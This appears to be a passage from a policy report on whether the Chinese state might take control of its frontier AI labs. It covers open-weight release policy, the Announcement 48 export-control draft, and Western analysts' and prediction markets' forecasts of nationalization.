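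Closing the lab would often be easier than owning it, since its rivals could serve most of its customers. Beijing would have more reason to take over if the lab had a model the state needed and its managers had hidden earlier escapes. Officials could then replace the managers and keep the team together. Even so, they might prefer a sale to Alibaba or Tencent, which would keep the lab running and leave a private company responsible for any later accident.

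## What state consolidation would mean for open-weight releases

Most of China's leading labs publish the weights of their best models, and a state project would have to decide whether to continue. Officials who fear a model can restrict its release long before they take over the company that built it, so foreigners might first notice tighter control when labs stop publishing weights.

### Why the labs publish their weights

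A company that downloads a model can run it without sending data to China, and can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or shuts down. This matters to foreign customers who distrust Chinese firms. ChinaTalk argues that the labs gained trust and users worldwide by being open, but gave up revenue.

Free models also spread quickly. In a March 2026 paper on China's open models for the US-China commission, Luong reports that developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. No other model family on Hugging Face had as many. A popular free model makes a young company well known, which helps it hire researchers and raise money, as it did for Moonshot and MiniMax.

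Chinese labs have put pressure on American prices too. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index, but a million tokens cost $1.20 from Moonshot and $4.81 from OpenAI, according to Luong. Open weights add to the pressure because any cloud company can host the model and compete on price.

Usage figures suggest that this works. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models processed about 87 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, compared with 19 trillion for American ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸大模型用量 連24周稱冠*. The same article warns that foreign revenue has not grown as fast and that OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market.

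Beijing had its own reasons to approve of open releases. Open models are cheap for Chinese businesses to adopt, and they reduce the country's dependence on foreign software. Luong traces official support for open-source AI back to the 2017 plan, and city and provincial governments have put money into it. Chinese labs also build on one another's work. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a video tool that ByteDance had adapted from a Qwen model.

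Luong does not settle whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips. If Beijing supported open models only because its labs were behind, it might withdraw that support once they caught up.

### From encouragement to export control

The first signs of a change came in May 2026, when Chinese legal experts discussed how to regulate open-source AI. They proposed a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive frontier models, either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

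*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 8 July, said the commerce ministry had held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies over the previous month. Officials from the NDRC, the state planning agency, also attended. Reuters cited three unnamed people. Two said the participants had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

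State media were still praising open releases two weeks after the Reuters report, when Science and Technology Daily hailed Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as the largest open model in the world. The ministry's meetings had evidently not produced a general ban on such releases.

They may have helped produce draft rules. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. In answers to reporters, reprinted by IT之家, the commerce ministry said it had consulted major companies beforehand. This fits the Reuters account, though the ministry named no companies.

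### What Announcement 48 would restrict

Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The bans would mainly cover hacking tools, agents for highly sensitive government and military systems, and models that companies trained on the state's most sensitive data.

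The licence requirement for "core technology" matters most to the frontier labs. It covers a large model's weights, along with its source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk quotes the three thresholds from the draft's annex:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten.

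A model qualifies if it ranks in the top ten for any one of overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not name an official ranking.

ChinaTalk and the law firms treat the 2-trillion threshold and training on "important data" as separate reasons for requiring a licence. Important data is a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the two tests side by side, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that the exceptions for important data don't remove the other thresholds. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times instead described the 2-trillion threshold as applying to models trained on important data, but the law firms' and ChinaTalk's reading is more reliable because it follows the individual entries in the draft.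 A lab therefore couldn't escape the size threshold by removing important data from its training data.

Another apparent contradiction concerns foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through an API. The difference is that a customer abroad who queries a model in China never receives the weights, whereas a company that installs the model on a foreign server moves them out of the country.

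### How the draft treats open models

The ministries exempt technology already in the public domain, including anything developers have released as open source or described in academic papers (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). Beijing is not trying to take back models that people have already downloaded.

A lab would need a licence to publish a new model above a threshold, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically. The ministry told Xinhua that in most cases exporters could ship as soon as they had filed (即报即出). The same treatment would apply to joint research abroad and to models that Chinese companies run on their own foreign clouds.

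How much an automatic licence would restrict the labs depends on how officials use it. If they approve every application, it is little more than registration (level 1). If they can keep a lab waiting while they ask about hacking abilities, they have a veto over releases (level 3). Akin noted in November that the ministry had not yet published all the details.

The licence requirement had not taken effect by early December 2026. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed two days later that the consultation had ended. Akin still described the rules as a proposal on 20 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed.

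However, the notice created a temporary duty to register exports that took effect on the day it came out. It applies in four cases:

- A company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad.
- A company licenses it for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the technology's owner or gains control of the owner, as would have happened with Manus.
- The commerce ministry specifically requires registration.

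Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count a licence for model weights as the second case, but the notice doesn't specify whether posting weights on a public website is equivalent to licensing them. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Given this uncertainty, a cautious lab would register before releasing weights.

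### Which models would need a licence

No Chinese model was known to meet the computing threshold in October. The size test is stricter. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, lists four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none.

The table applies the draft to the best-known models.

| Model | Threshold it meets | Would it need a licence? |
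|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Size, at 2.8 trillion parameters | Not for the published weights, but for private parts such as training code |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.8 Max | Size, at more than 2 trillion | For any part that Alibaba has not published |
| Alibaba Qwen 4 Max | Ranking, at ninth for web development | Yes, if Alibaba published the weights or installed them abroad |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ranking, at first for usage | Not for the published weights, but for private parts |
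| Z.ai GLM-5.5, not yet released | Size, at a planned 3 trillion | Yes, for the first release |

The ranking threshold is the least predictable. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had no Chinese model in its overall top ten in mid-October, when the draft came out. But Kimi K3 was tenth for coding, one point ahead of a Xiaomi model, and a September version of Qwen 3.8 Max was tenth for web development, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Five weeks later, IT之家 reported that this version of Qwen had fallen to 20th and the new Qwen 4 Max was ninth. Alibaba might have needed a licence for the older model in October but not in November, unless the model's size already brought it under the rules.

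A threshold based on usage would also cover much weaker models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that trails the frontier, led OpenRouter's ranking in early October. A newer version ranked first two weeks later, with nearly 34 trillion tokens, according to HK01's *DeepSeek新模型暴增801%登頂！OpenRouter榜單中國AI包辦全球前五*. If officials accepted OpenRouter's data, the most popular Chinese models would meet the threshold regardless of their abilities.

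The test also has a timing problem. According to Akin, the ranking counts at the moment of export, but a model that nobody has used has no usage figures or public votes. A lab that published its weights on launch day might therefore avoid this test, while one that first sold the model online for a few months could fall under the rules because the model had become popular.

More models will soon meet the size threshold. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to Bloomberg. Labs could avoid the threshold by building models just under 2 trillion parameters. They also have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because technology already published would be exempt. A rush of releases followed by a quiet period could therefore reflect only this deadline.

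### Open weights at each level of control

At level 1, the labs would register their models and keep publishing. This is roughly the present situation.

Informal pressure, at level 2, could delay a release without leaving a public trace. An official might ask a founder to wait until after a summit, remove some hacking data or hold back the largest version. Some companies already take such precautions. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August only after reviewing its security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. They do not report that officials asked for this.

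Under licensed publication, at level 3, Chinese labs would probably release older or smaller open models. The best public Chinese models are already six to seven months behind the best American ones. If regulators held each large model for another six months, the best open Chinese model would be about a year behind when it was released. Many businesses would still use it for routine work, but developers who wanted the strongest free model would have a reason to look elsewhere. Foreign customers could keep paying for online access to the newest Chinese model, since the draft does not restrict that.

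The legal experts' idea of limiting a sensitive model to domestic use would be hard to combine with open weights, because anyone in China who downloaded the weights could copy them to a server abroad. Regulators would have to limit access to approved companies and track the copies, and the model would then no longer be open in any useful sense.

At level 4, the most likely outcome is a closed state model beside open commercial ones. Researchers from several labs would train the state model on a shared cluster, while DeepSeek or Alibaba kept publishing open models. Google has long done something similar for commercial reasons, with its closed Gemini models and smaller open-weight Gemma models. The arrangement would be harder to maintain in a secret project, because a researcher who returned to DeepSeek would remember what had worked on the state model. Officials might therefore want to review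 the company's commercial models and papers.

Formal absorption (level 5) would let the state block all of a lab's releases, but the state wouldn't have to. The state-run Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its weights, and a state owner could do the same with DeepSeek's. A complete stop would be most likely in a war or if leaders came to see frontier models mainly as weapons.

### Secrecy and lost influence

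The argument for secrecy is that openness helps China's competitors. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary in Hong Kong's HK01, describes Announcement 48 as a sign that Beijing now treats its leading technologies as strategic state assets. It notes that Chinese solar companies exported equipment and know-how and later had to compete with the foreign firms they had helped.

DeepSeek's R1 popularized large mixture-of-experts designs, and Luong reports that they are now standard in leading models everywhere. American labs with far more compute could presumably gain more from a good Chinese idea than its inventors did.

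Labs that publish a model's weights usually keep the training code and data private, according to ChinaTalk. Beijing could protect many of a lab's secrets by restricting papers and code while still letting the lab release weights.

If China halted open-weight releases, it would lose influence that it has spent several years gaining. Foreign developers could keep the models they had, but those would become outdated within a year or so, and developers would probably build their next generation of software on someone else's models. Chinese companies and local governments that build on free models would suffer too. Customers who refuse to send their data to China would find closed access a poor substitute.

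Washington could reduce this influence whatever Beijing did. Some American experts already want the US government to regulate the use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. If American and European customers could no longer use these models, Beijing would lose less by ending open-weight releases, although it would still have reason to keep users in poorer countries.

Beijing has more to lose than to gain from keeping ordinary models secret, especially while its labs trail. But publicly releasing a model that can break into well-defended networks, or that contains an advance the Americans lack, could destroy most of its value to the state. The draft rules fit this distinction, since they ban the export of hacking tools but promise quick licences for open-source models. Consolidation would therefore be more likely to close the strongest models than to end open release altogether.

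### What a halt in releases would reveal

A leading private lab may stop publishing its weights simply to earn more, though many observers would suspect that the state had taken control. When the weights are public, customers can buy the same model from a rival host, and some hosts run it better than its developer does. A report from a Chinese government research institute, summarised in IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026), found that the same model could run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another.

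The same report found that average Chinese prices on a standardised measure nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Typical foreign models cost about 118 yuan, so a Chinese lab with a strong closed model could raise its price a long way before reaching American levels.

It is hard to tell why Alibaba kept Qwen 4 closed. Ding and Anderson report the decision alongside other companies' efforts to reduce their models' hacking abilities after the draft rules came out, and publishing the weights might also have required registration. But Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before Announcement 48, so a commercial explanation is at least as plausible. Companies can have reasons to close a flagship model without a state takeover. Meta, an American company that had published its Llama models for years, was reportedly considering doing so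 in late 2025.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a halt in open-weight releases should change a forecast. Suppose Beijing has a 5% chance of consolidating the labs in a given year, and a particular lab would stop publishing weights in 60% of cases with consolidation and 20% of cases without it. If that lab then stopped, the chance that consolidation was under way would rise from 5% to about 14%. A simultaneous halt at all the leading labs would be stronger evidence, because commercial motives would rarely lead them all to stop at once. If such a halt had a 40% chance with consolidation and a 2% chance without it, the chance that consolidation was under way would rise to about 51%.

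Other details would help distinguish the two explanations. A company that closed its models to make money would advertise the paid service and probably keep publishing small models to attract developers. If the state had put the lab to work on a secret project, the lab might withhold its newest model from sale, stop publishing papers, and give up revenue without explanation. Repeated refusals of the supposedly automatic licences would point to tighter state control over releases, but not to a change in who owned or ran the lab.

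Continued releases would not rule out consolidation either. A company absorbed into a state project could train its best model in secret while publishing a weaker one every few months, and foreigners who judged Chinese AI by its open models would see nothing unusual.

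## How Western analysts' forecasts differ

Western analysts have only partial information about Beijing's dealings with the labs, and their forecasts differ. Some expected a state takeover in 2026. Others think Beijing will keep steering private companies, and several doubt that it is racing towards AGI.

### A takeover in 2026

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early forecast of a state AGI project. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the United States needed a government-led AGI programme, and that Washington would then commit fully to one. American officials have since built closer ties with the labs, but no such programme is publicly known. The essay was mainly about the United States and did not focus on who would own the Chinese labs.

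*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario that includes a timeline of events in China. The scenario is based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows DeepCent, a fictional company that stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and its best lab is about six months behind the Americans. The Party's general secretary prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies, but hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins nationalizing AI research. Companies start sharing information immediately. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, where they share methods, data and computers. A guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant houses a huge new data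 centre and, eventually, the researchers.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, nearly half of China's AI computing power works for a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional Chinese AI company. That would be about 6% of the world's total. A shorter summary of the scenario puts 10% of the world's total in China's Centralized Development Zone.

The table compares the story with the public record.

| Prediction for 2026 | Situation in December 2026 |
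|---|---|
| China's best lab is about six months behind | Six to seven months, for public models |
| The Party leader commits fully to an AI push because of AGI | The five-year plan promises to "explore" paths to AGI, and wide use remains the priority |
| The state begins to nationalize AI research | State-backed investors own roughly 5% of DeepSeek, and its founder still controls it |
| Companies share research through an official system | No such system is publicly known |
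| Nearly half of China's AI computing works for one group | The leading labs still train separately |
| More than 80% of new chips go to one guarded zone | No such zone is publicly known |

*AI 2027*'s estimate of China's lag was good, but its political predictions have not come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecast for 2025 and 2026 better grounded than the rest because they could extend trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. One leader's decision to nationalize an industry doesn't follow such a trend.

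Part of the scenario could still be happening in secret, and its merger of research teams doesn't finish until 2027. But suppliers, rival labs or satellite analysts would almost certainly notice if most of China's new AI chips went to a single nuclear plant.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on 12 February 2026, on the blog of their research group, the AI Futures Project. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* covers 2025, which is too early to judge the scenario's nationalization story. In a comment on the grading, the AI Futures Project conceded that the scenario's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025 was too high.

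The forecasters have also moved their timetable back. According to a trader's comment on Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, their December 2025 update showed that Kokotajlo expected events to start unfolding in 2029 and Lifland in 2030. Beijing's takeover of the labs might simply come later too. However, China's leader in *AI 2027* acts when the country is about six months behind and short of chips, and both were already true in 2026.

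### Five conditions for harsher measures

The Cairo Review predicted in June 2026 that Beijing would keep steering the labs, and named five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures. The article gives no dates or probabilities. The table lists these conditions alongside events up to December.

| Condition | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lab or model becomes indispensable and resists state guidance | No open refusal is known |
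| A major safety or political incident occurs | Hackers have misused Chinese models, but no major incident is known |
| War, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten access to computing and models | Partly met: Washington has limited large chip rentals since November |
| American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with different incentives | Arguably met for hacking, since China's security minister named Claude Mythos as a threat |
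| Labs use offshore computing or foreign capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable | Partly met: Moonshot trains abroad, and Beijing has moved against some foreign deals |

Three of the five conditions were therefore at least arguably present within six months, and Beijing's response fits the prediction. The commerce ministry proposed export licences for the strongest models, and officials reportedly discussed limits on who could fund AI start-ups, but the state did not take over any labs. Tighter licensing and restrictions on overseas access were among the first moves predicted in the article.

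The prediction was fairly safe, though, because officials were already meeting companies about foreign access around the time the article appeared, and almost any new control short of a takeover would have fitted it.

The article also warns that AI capable of improving itself may be less than a year away, yet its writer still expects Beijing to steer the labs rather than formally absorb them. An analyst's belief in AGI therefore doesn't determine what they predict for the labs.

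Lin, a former CIA analyst, sees less planning in Beijing's behaviour. In his account, also from June 2026, the government lets companies compete, draws the winners closer to the state and then tries to suppress the price wars it once encouraged. He calls this improvising. He expects every period of free competition to end in government direction, though he does not predict state ownership. He also thinks American policy can delay Beijing's co-opting of China's most valuable firms but can't prevent it.

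His main example was DeepSeek, which was then negotiating a $7.35 billion funding round that the national AI fund was supposed to lead. The fund eventually bought only 0.28% of the company, which left DeepSeek much more independent than the talks had suggested.

Yu finds more planning in China's approach, which she calls "managed pluralism" in her September 2026 essay. Companies compete within an arrangement the state builds and governs. Officials plan power stations, data centres, chip production and university places together. For example, new wind and solar bases in the north-west accompany clusters of data centres, and government policy guarantees a minimum demand for domestic chips.

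Yu describes the present system more than she forecasts its future. But her account implies that the state can gain power over the labs through the electricity, chips and graduates they need. Much of that change would not appear in the labs' share registers.

### How committed Beijing already is

The Jamestown Foundation thinks the state is much more committed. In the medium term, it expects new national programmes that use large models to help run the economy and public services. Hannas and colleagues at CSET report plans to extend Wuhan's embodied-AI project nationwide.

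Neither forecast requires Beijing to take over DeepSeek or Alibaba. The programmes that Jamestown expects could run on private companies' models.

In a ChinaTalk exchange between a sceptic and a believer in early 2025, the sceptic doubted that Beijing was racing towards AGI at all. He cited a statement by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science commission, that China would not "blindly follow trends", and the months Baidu waited in 2023 for permission to offer its chatbot to the public. The believer replied that Ding was being diplomatic, and that a government can be cautious about AGI because it takes the technology seriously.

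Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, took a similar view to the sceptic's when he testified to Congress in April 2026. He said Chinese policymakers and the AI industry were running "several different AI races" and cared most about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into physical machines. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to shortages of computing power and capital. The second explanation leaves more room for change, because if China is avoiding giant training runs for lack of chips, it might attempt them once it has enough.

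The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also argues that the word "race" obscures the two countries' different goals. But its summary attributes Chinese innovation to state planning, whereas Lin gives market forces at least as much credit. Analysts who agree that China isn't racing for AGI can therefore disagree about how much the state directs Chinese companies.

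Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI, and cites Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 chip as the clearest sign. After Washington approved limited exports of the H200, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, even though it outperforms the domestic chips available to them.

Lin reports the same policy and explains it as support for Huawei. The policy would also suit a government that expected AGI in the 2030s, which might accept weaker models now in exchange for chips that Washington can't cut off later. Beijing's choice is therefore good evidence that it doesn't expect AGI to decide everything in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about its longer-term plans.

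### Forecasts with numbers

No public forecast with a clear resolution rule appears to cover whether Beijing will formally absorb a named Chinese lab. The closest is the option "CCP nationalizes AI Research" in the Manifold market on *AI 2027*; the market runs to the end of 2026. The market's creator explained how some other options would resolve, but the page has no specific rule for this one, so one trader could count state shareholdings as nationalization while another waited for a decree.

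A second market, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, has more detailed criteria. A government must invest at least $10 billion, and "the project must be a single project, not a collection of small grants". Nationalizing a lab worth more than $10 billion would also count, as would forcing several smaller labs to merge, even if the state owned no part of the merged lab. China's national AI fund would not qualify, because it has about $9 billion and spreads it over many companies.

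Metaculus, a site that combines people's forecasts, has two related questions. *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* is about whether that group will be part of a nationalized organisation in any country. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers only the United States.

| Question | Probability | When | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
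| China nationalizes AI research by the end of 2026 (Manifold) | 9% | March 2026 | 61 |
| The US or China creates an AI "Manhattan Project" by 2026 (Manifold) | 34% | July 2025 | 7 |
| The same, by 2030 (Manifold) | 77% | July 2025 | 7 |
| A nationalized organisation develops the first AGI (Metaculus) | 12% | Late 2024 | 69 |
| The US government takes control of an American AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20% | October 2025 | 82 |

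Only the 9% figure is about China alone, and it comes from a small play-money market whose question includes an undefined term. The 77% figure can't be used to estimate the chance of Chinese state ownership, because an American project that left ownership unchanged would count as a yes.

In October 2025, Metaculus was preparing a better question, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, which had not yet opened for predictions. It separates "soft" from "hard" nationalization. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI but no Chinese lab, so a Chinese lab could fit only under the general options for "any" or "other" frontier AI companies.

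Forecasters can also start from history. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that Washington led 23% of earlier AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 78% of megaprojects. A forecaster who thinks of AGI as a megaproject therefore starts with a probability of government leadership more than three times as high as one who thinks of it as the next step in AI. The government mostly led through consortia and private contracts, which don't require it to own a company. There appears to be no equivalent count for China.

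### Where the disagreements lie

The table groups the main works and places their expectations on the five-level scale, which is not the writers' own.

| View of Beijing | Works | Main evidence | Level it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes over AI research | *AI 2027* | Trends and tabletop exercises | 5 |
| It steers private labs | The Cairo Review, Lin, Yu | Policy tools and company behaviour | 2 to 4, with 5 possible in a crisis |
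| It is already deeply committed to AGI | Jamestown Foundation, Hannas and colleagues | Official texts and state projects | 4 |
| It is not racing to AGI | ChinaTalk, Chan, Lawfare | Budgets, chips and policy priorities | 1 or 2 for now |

Some of the disagreement is about words. In June 2026, two commentators drew different conclusions from reports that Washington and Beijing were both considering stakes in AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Trump is Taking a Page Out of China’s Sovereign AI Playbook*, argued that the two governments were converging on direct participation in the industry. Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, argued that similar purchases concealed very different strategies. Both could accept the same list of shareholdings, because they disagree about what the governments intend to do with them.

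The choice of evidence matters at least as much. Jamestown relies on Party documents, which show what officials want people to work towards but not how much they would sacrifice for it. Budgets and chip purchases are better evidence of that, but they change only after officials have changed their minds. Company behaviour shows how much freedom the labs have today, but it could mislead if a crisis changed the rules. Lin's DeepSeek example also shows the risk of treating a deal as evidence before it closes.

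Analysts disagree more deeply about what the state would gain. In *AI 2027*, researchers make better use of scarce chips once they share methods and data. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized lab could fall behind if it lost its best researchers or worked more slowly, even with privileged access to state computers. There is no past takeover to test either view against.

Forecasts also depend on how quickly AI is assumed to advance. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, AI advances more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Chinese leaders realise in both scenarios that they are falling behind, but in the slower one they respond with a much bigger effort to build their own chip-making machines. With more time, Beijing can try to end the chip shortage instead of rushing to pool the chips it has.

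The analysts also differ on how Beijing would react to American progress. In *AI 2027*, the leadership decides to nationalize because it fears losing the race. The Cairo Review gives more weight to the risk that each government will mistake the other's closer ties with its labs for a military project.

Even a government that believed in AGI might not begin by taking ownership of the labs. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, argues that states will want control once they take AGI seriously. The post is mainly about the United States. In its scenario, a few officials visit each lab to follow its progress informally, and legal control comes later if AGI seems imminent. The post supports the motive for state control in *AI 2027*, but its first step is much closer to the one in the Cairo Review.

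### How one assumption moves a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that Beijing will formally absorb at least one frontier lab by the end of 2030. She starts with three invented numbers:

- There is a 30% chance that China's leaders come to see AGI as close and decisive.
- If they do, there is a 20% chance that they absorb a lab.
- If they don't, there is still a 2% chance, for example because of a war or a failing company.

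The first two numbers give 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. The other possibility adds 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4%, so her forecast is about 7%.

She then reads *AI 2027* and becomes convinced that state control would speed up research. She raises only the second number, from 20% to 60%, so her forecast becomes 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 19%. That is more than double her earlier forecast, although she has learned nothing new about what Chinese leaders believe.

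If she instead kept the 20% and raised the chance that leaders would see AGI as close and decisive to 80%, her forecast would be about 16%. With both changes, it would be 48%.
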